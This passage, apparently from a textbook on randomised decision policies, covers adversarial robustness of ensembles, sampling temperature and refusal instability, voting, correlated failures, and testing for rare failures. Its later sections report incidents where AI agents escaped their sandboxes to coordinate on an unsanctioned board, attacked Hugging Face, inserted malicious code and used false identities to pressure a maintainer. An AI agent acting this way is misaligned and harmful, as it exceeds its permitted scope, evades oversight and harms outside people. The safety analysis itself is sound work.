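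Their later paper explains when mixing can work. For two classifiers with adversarial risks η₁ and η₂, let P be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a mixture beats both classifiers if and only if

`P > |η₁ − η₂|`

The best mixture is then a fair coin flip between the two classifiers, which has a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. With risks of 50 and 60 per cent and P = 30 per cent, the coin flip lowers the risk to 40 per cent. If the difference in risk is larger than P, no mixture does better than always using the better classifier.

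According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker could fool the second classifier in the 2020 mixture on every picture (an adversarial risk of 100 per cent). The tested version used the adversarially trained network 80 per cent of the time, and attacks fooled that network on at least 58 per cent of pictures. An attacker can therefore make the mixture err at least 80 per cent of the time on those pictures and at least 20 per cent of the time on the rest. The mixture's adversarial risk is at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2, or about 55 per cent, so its accuracy under attack is at most about 45 per cent, not the reported 55 per cent.

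Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained each new network on attacks against the whole mixture so far. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for one type of network.

| Method | Networks run per picture | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 48.72% | 80.96% |
| Random choice among four networks trained separately | 1 | 51.43% | 80.99% |
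| Random choice among four networks trained as a mixture | 1 | 52.13% | 83.54% |
| Combined answer of four networks | 4 | 52.15% | 85.07% |

The mixture gains about three percentage points over a single network. A deterministic combination of four networks gains just as much, so the advantage of drawing one network at random is that it needs a quarter of the computation per picture.

Defences that rely on noise or random choice at run time have generally fared badly, and researchers have broken many of them by letting the opponent adapt to the randomness. But the certificates from smoothing cover every change within the radius, including those an adaptive opponent finds.

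### Sampling temperature

Language models write one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called *temperature* decides how strongly the draw favours high scores:

`probability of a token proportional to e^(score/T)`

This is the formula for the maximum-entropy policy, with the temperature T in place of the entropy coefficient. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88 per cent at T = 1 and 98 per cent at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which engineers call *greedy decoding*.

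### One prompt, many tries

With greedy decoding, the answer to a given prompt should be the same every time, so it is harmful always or never. A sampled answer is harmful at some rate p. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n tries grows in the same way as the robot's chance of falling off the ledge:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each independent try has a probability p = 0.001 of success, the chance of at least one success in n = 1,000 tries is 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, a designer could allow at most ten tries. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention the same problem for classifiers, where a random classifier is easier to beat if the attacker gets several independent attempts and needs only one success.

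Suppose 1,000 people send the same prompt, and greedy decoding gives whichever kind of answer, harmful or harmless, is more likely.

| Harmful share of sampled answers | Harmful answers, greedy | Harmful answers, sampled (average) | Chance of at least one, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 0 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 100% |

Greedy decoding is safer when the harmful answer is the less likely one, and much safer if one harmful answer is also enough to cause a disaster. Sampling is safer when the most likely answer is harmful, the damage adds up over many uses, and getting some harmless answers makes a difference. In the last row, sampling prevents 400 harmful answers, but it doesn't help a designer who needs to prevent all of them.

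Greedy decoding also limits the number of tries less than it seems to. An attacker who gets the same refusal each time can reword the prompt, which may produce a different answer, so the attacker tries new prompts instead of drawing repeated samples from the same one.

The formula uses the rate for a single prompt, so an average over many prompts can mislead. An average of 0.1 per cent may mean that every prompt has this rate, so that 1,000 tries on any of them give a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer. It may also mean that one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful answer and the others never do. In that case, the chance for a randomly chosen prompt stays at 0.1 per cent however many times it is repeated.

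The same ambiguity affects how we judge an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with tools. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on each run of every task, it will succeed at least once in five runs 99.97 per cent of the time, but all five times only 33 per cent of the time. If it always fails on a fifth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, both figures are 80 per cent. A user who can check the results and keep a good one needs only one success, while a user who has to rely on every run needs all five.

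### Measured refusals at different temperatures

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much random sampling affects refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four openly available models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the classification differed between the five seeds.

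| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The first row should be zero. Larsen attributes the differences to rounding in graphics processors and to inconsistent judging, which alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 cases for Qwen 2.5. "Always or never" is therefore only roughly true of greedy decoding in practice, and a designer who needs identical outputs has to test for them.

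A higher temperature made the decisions less stable but not more harmful on average. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0 per cent. Larsen warns against taking this as a safety gain, since answers at high temperature may be too incoherent to be useful.

Labels changed most often for requests for copyrighted text and were nearly unanimous for requests about self-harm. The average rate therefore combines many prompts that the models reliably refuse with a minority where another try can change the outcome. A single test reveals little about that minority. With Llama, one answer at T = 1 matched the label that Larsen derived from many samples only 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent for greedy decoding.

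These models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the requests were plain, with no attempt to get round the refusal. The judges were also imperfect, and two of them agreed on 89 per cent of the answers that both labelled. The rates could be different for larger models, agents or determined attackers.

### Majority voting

A designer can run a model several times and take the most common answer. The results below assume that there are only two possible answers and that each run is independently right with the same probability.

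| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting moves the result towards the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. This removes errors caused by random sampling but makes systematic errors more certain. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found a similar pattern in image classification, where going from one vote to five raised the method's certified accuracy but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images. The paper attributes the gain to easy images, where the right answer was already ahead and more votes increased its lead.

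Voting can be very effective against rare harmful answers. If a model wrongly agrees to a request in 0.1 per cent of independent runs, a majority of five runs will wrongly agree about once in 100 million votes. Over 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63 per cent to about one in 100,000. But if the model wrongly agrees in 60 per cent of runs, voting raises the rate to 68 per cent. Voting also needs answers that a program can count, such as "refuse" and "comply" or a number. Two essays almost never match word for word, so the designer would have to apply the vote to the decision to answer and then sample the text separately.

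### Whether copies of a model fail independently

The table of votes assumes independent failures. Separate random seeds make the copies' draws independent, but the copies share the same weights and may face the same misleading prompt. If the failure rate depends on the situation, they will tend to fail in the same situations.

Here are three ways in which a model can fail 1 per cent of the time on average.

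| Where the failures come from | Correlation between two copies | Majority of 5 fails | All 5 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% failure rate in every situation | 0 | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A 50% failure rate in 2% of situations | 0.49 | 1% | 0.06% |
| Certain failure in 1% of situations | 1 | 1% | 1% |

In the second row, the draws are still independent within each situation, but voting doesn't help. A designer who tested each copy separately would see a 1 per cent failure rate in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, she would have to run several copies in the same situation and count how often they fail together.

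As with the coins, even a small correlation removes most of the benefit of having many copies. At a correlation of 0.1, the average loss of 1,200 copies varies as much as the average loss of about ten independent copies.

Using different models should help, but results from classifiers suggest caution. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four networks separately from different random starting points. If each had the same adversarial risk as the single network, 51 per cent, and no change to a picture fooled more than one of them, choosing among them at random could have lowered the risk to as little as 13 per cent. The measured risk was 49 per cent, so most attacks that worked on one network must have worked on the others. However, the attacker was looking for shared weaknesses, and ordinary errors may overlap less.

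Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to contain a program.

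The message board is better evidence than the count of 700 that the agents' decisions were correlated, because agents that coordinate through a shared channel aren't making independent choices. About 700 would also have joined if every agent had decided independently with a probability of 58 per cent. A safety case that gave each agent an independent 1 per cent chance of joining an attack would have predicted 12 participants, with very little chance of more than 30.

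We can't tell from the incident how much of the common behaviour came from the messages and how much from similar models facing the same task. Blocking the messages would remove only the first cause. To separate the two, a designer could run isolated copies on each of several tasks and compare how many misbehave on each one. If the number varies much more between tasks than independent draws would allow, the copies share a weakness that different seeds won't remove.

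## Carrying out the draw and testing the policy

A mixture limits harm only if its users carry it out as computed. A draw can be biased or predictable, an operator can overrule it, and the policy can fail in ways its designer didn't foresee. The designer therefore has to check both the draw and its results.

### What the draw must satisfy

The clinic can carry out its mixture of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 with a single die. A throw of 1, 2 or 3 selects drug A, 4 or 5 selects drug B, and 6 selects drug C. A computer can do the same with a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

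The device must pick each action with the probability that the designer computed, though small errors usually do little damage. If the device shifts a share δ of the total probability from some actions to others, the expected loss rises by at most δ times the gap between the largest and smallest losses in the table. In the clinic this gap is six days, so an error of one percentage point raises the expected loss by at most 0.06 days. Rare actions need more care. If a device picks an action once in a thousand draws instead of once in a million, the error is only about 0.1 percentage points, but any disaster from that action becomes a thousand times more likely.

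The draw must also be independent of the uncertain facts, as Delage and colleagues assume. Suppose the clinic chooses the drug by the date, and the strains also vary with the date. At worst, every patient has a strain that the day's drug treats badly, and the average illness lasts 9.5 days, compared with at most 9 days if the clinic always uses drug A.

When there is an opponent, the result of the draw must stay secret until it is too late for them to respond. Most computers use a *pseudo-random number generator*, a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can compute every future draw.

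Eddie Tipton, the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association in the United States, rigged lottery draws by adding code to the program that picked the winning numbers. The code made the numbers predictable on a few dates each year, and he and his associates won prizes in several states before he pleaded guilty in 2017. The program worked normally on all other dates, so a statistical test of its everyday output would probably have found nothing wrong.

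A designer can keep a draw secret and still let others check it later. Before the draw, she publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed, a code that is easy to compute from the seed but practically impossible to reverse. Someone else then adds a second number, so she can't choose a seed to get the draw she wants. After the action is over, she reveals her seed, and anyone can check that the two numbers produce the recorded draw.

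### Vetoes and redraws

Someone who dislikes the result of a draw may want to deviate from it, but even an occasional redraw changes the policy's probabilities. Consider a game in which a player picks A or B and loses 1 if her opponent picks the same letter. If she picks each with probability one half, her worst-case expected loss is 0.5. Now suppose she redraws once whenever the first draw selects B. She gets A on the first draw half the time and on the second draw a quarter of the time, for a total of 75 per cent. An opponent who knows this will pick A, which raises her expected loss to 0.75.

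| Redraws allowed after a B | Probability of A | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.5 |
| One | 75% | 0.75 |
| Two | 87.5% | 0.875 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 |

To detect vetoes, the designer should record every draw as well as every action taken. If she has only the actions, she needs many of them. For example, a fair coin selects A at least 21 times in 30 about 2 per cent of the time, while a coin that is tossed once more whenever the first toss selects B does so about 80 per cent of the time.

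If the operator learns something new, such as that a road is flooded, the designer should remove the affected action or narrow the uncertainty set, and then compute a new mixture. Redrawing from the old mixture keeps the remaining actions in their old proportions, which may no longer be best.

The policy needs a similar correction if reviewers can reject sampled plans. If they reject plans that make up a fifth of a quantilizer's probability, and redraw until they accept one, each remaining plan becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely. With q = 0.1, the cap on a plan's probability therefore rises from 10 to 12.5 times its base probability. Using q = 0.125 restores the cap of 10 if reviewers still reject a fifth of the plans by probability.

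### Testing under every model

A test of the finished policy can reveal mistakes in the computation, the software and the draw. It has four steps:

1. Define a failure and the highest acceptable failure rate before looking at any results.
2. Build a simulator or a test condition for each model in the uncertainty set.
3. Run the whole policy many times under each model, with a new draw each time.
4. Compute an upper limit on the failure rate for each model, and judge the policy by the highest.

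If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no run fails, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/n. No failures in 3,000 runs therefore supports a rate below about 0.1 per cent. A few failures raise the limit, but the test is still useful.

| Failures in 3,000 runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
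|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

With 20 models, the designer computes 20 limits, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If she wants 95 per cent confidence that all 20 are correct at once, she can allow each a 0.25 per cent chance of error. If a model's n runs produce no failures, its limit is then about 6/n, so she needs about 6,000 runs per model, or 120,000 in total, to bring each limit down to 0.1 per cent.

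She needs only 3,000 runs per model if she just wants to pass or reject the policy, and decides in advance to reject it if it fails even once under any model. A policy with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent under at least one model would then pass at most about 5 per cent of the time, because it would have to complete all 3,000 of that model's runs without failing.

Tests of the whole policy can miss a dangerous action that is rarely drawn. Suppose the policy picks an action 1 per cent of the time, and that action fails in a tenth of its uses. It then causes a failure about once in 1,000 runs of the policy, and a test of 3,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of showing no such failure. Running the action alone 3,000 times would produce about 300 failures. For a single decision, the policy's failure rate is the average of the actions' failure rates, weighted by how often the policy picks each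 one, so a tester can run each action separately and combine the results.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

The *Incident Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 provides a real count to practise on. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

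Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent. If the runs were independent and alike, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 4 to 14 per cent. But AISI tested seven AI systems, and they behaved very differently from one another.

| System | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
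| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8 per cent figure is an average weighted by how many runs AISI gave each system, and it doesn't match the rate of any one of them. If Mythos 5 had done all the runs at its observed rate, the figure would have been about 21 per cent. A designer who wants to limit worst-case harm should look at the row with the highest rate.

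Even that row combines different test conditions. AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. This may have encouraged rule-breaking, but agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct prompts. A tester would have to count the runs with faulty prompts separately from those with correct ones to find out how much the prompts mattered.

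The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one agent's sustained line of activity. The intervals above are therefore too narrow. A correlation of only 0.02 between runs would make the 122 runs about as informative as 36 independent ones, and would widen the overall interval to about 3 to 22 per cent.

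AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The count shows that the behaviour is not extremely rare under these conditions, but it isn't a failure rate for agents in ordinary use.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Measuring rare failures takes far more runs than most designers can carry out. To estimate a rate p with a standard error of ε, a tester needs about p/ε² runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes 10 million runs.

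Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this by forecasting from near misses. A prompt that a language model refuses every time in a test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by repeated sampling, or compute it directly for a particular harmful text from the probabilities that the language model gives each token. The method then has three steps:

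1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt in the test.
2. Take the ten highest, and fit a line that relates the logarithm of the number of prompts to −ln(−ln p), where p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among that many prompts.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, giving probabilities of 0.2 and 1.7 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have shown no failures.

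Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

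The forecast depends heavily on which ten prompts rank highest. It also assumes that users' prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. A designer who doubts this would need a separate forecast for every distribution of prompts in her uncertainty set.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the measured failure rate. Suppose one problem in 1,000 contains a certain fraction, and a system fails on half of those problems and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.05 per cent, so there is a 61 per cent chance that 1,000 ordinary runs will include no failures. If the tester puts the fraction into half of her 1,000 problems, she will see about 250 failures. Such problems are now 500 times as common as in ordinary use, so she counts each failure as 1/500 and gets a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent.

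Kim and colleagues found this kind of clustering in arithmetic problems whose names and numbers vary. In one problem, about 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's openly available model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which inputs cause failures and tests them more often, which reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. It also keeps drawing some inputs from the original distribution, so that a failure in a neglected region can't receive an enormous weight.

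Two other methods look for rare answers to a single prompt.

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change a language model's weights to make the failure more likely, then correct for the change. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in their easiest setting to verify. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each, about 95 per cent of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of 16 of the true value.
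- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged. They pause the generation of many answers, copy the promising beginnings, drop some of the others and adjust the weights to compensate. The estimate is correct on average however they choose what to copy, but a poor choice wastes effort. In a test with a true rate of about one in 80,000, the best settings were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and some others were worse than plain sampling.

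A result of zero from such a method doesn't show that the failure is impossible. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that some estimators return exactly zero for the rarest events because they never find a case, while others are biased. In their tests on small language models, the best method depended on whether overestimates or underestimates were penalised more. One that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, as they usually are for a designer guarding against disaster.

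### Reproducing a failure

After a failure, investigators want to run the same case again, but a rare failure may not recur even in many new runs. With the seed, they can repeat the original draw immediately, as long as everything else is the same.

For an AI agent, much else can differ. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that one different token can change which tool an agent uses, and with it everything that follows. A seed can't stop a web page or a database from changing between runs. To replay a run, investigators also need

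- the version of the language model and its settings
- the full text it received, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of tools
- the results that each tool returned
- the versions and timing of the programs that turn its text into actions.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but the output can still vary. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen.

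According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt mainly to *batching*. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the additions, so the answer to one person's prompt can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed graphics processors for finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this as the main cause, because a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result every time.

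*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Making the calculations independent of the batch made all 1,000 answers the same, but the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34 per cent. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampled answers repeatable too. The problem persists wherever operators don't use such fixes, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) still describes it in both production and offline use.

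Rounding can also affect a randomised policy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that it can slightly shift token probabilities when the temperature is above zero. These shifts barely change a mixture's expected loss, but they can make a replayed run diverge from the original even with the right seed, so investigators should have a record of the tokens and actions themselves. A designer also shouldn't use variation from batching in place of a proper draw, because she doesn't know the probabilities of that variation and an opponent who sends many requests might be able to influence it.

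### Explaining a draw to the people it affects

A clinic that uses a randomised policy has to tell doctors and patients that the treatment was chosen at random, which Grand-Clément sees as a practical drawback. Two patients in the same state of health may get different treatments, and the same patient may get a different one at the next visit. He describes randomisation as delegating part of the decision to a random number generator, and asks how anyone would explain this to practitioners.

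The evidence on what people think of such draws is mixed. Delage and colleagues list studies in which people randomise because they want to avoid regret over a difficult choice, can't rank the options, or care about fairness. In other studies, people randomise by mistake or dislike doing it. But most of this work is about choices people make for themselves, so it doesn't show whether a patient would accept a drug that a hospital picked by lot, or whether a family would accept that way of choosing after the treatment failed.

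Supporters of lotteries reply that a draw can be fairer than a person's judgement. Delage and colleagues describe randomising as a quick, cheap aid that avoids unintended bias and deliberate interference. Ancient Athens often chose public officials by lot, and Renaissance Venice used a partly random procedure to choose its head of state, so that no faction could easily impose its will. More recently, British Columbia and Ontario used randomly selected panels of citizens to propose changes to their electoral rules.

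This reply works best when the people affected have equal claims and face the same probabilities. In the clinic, every patient whose strain is unknown has the same chance of each drug, and no doctor can favour a friend. But a mixture that limits harm isn't always a fair lottery. In the example of the guard and two buildings, the best mixture protects the people in the second building on only 29 per cent of days. An equal draw would treat both groups alike but raise the worst-case expected loss.

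The clinic can publish its probabilities in advance and explain that no drug is best against every strain. It should also weigh the benefit of the draw against the difficulty of defending it. The draw saves half a day of illness in the worst case, so if doctors would keep overruling it, the clinic may do better by giving everyone drug A.
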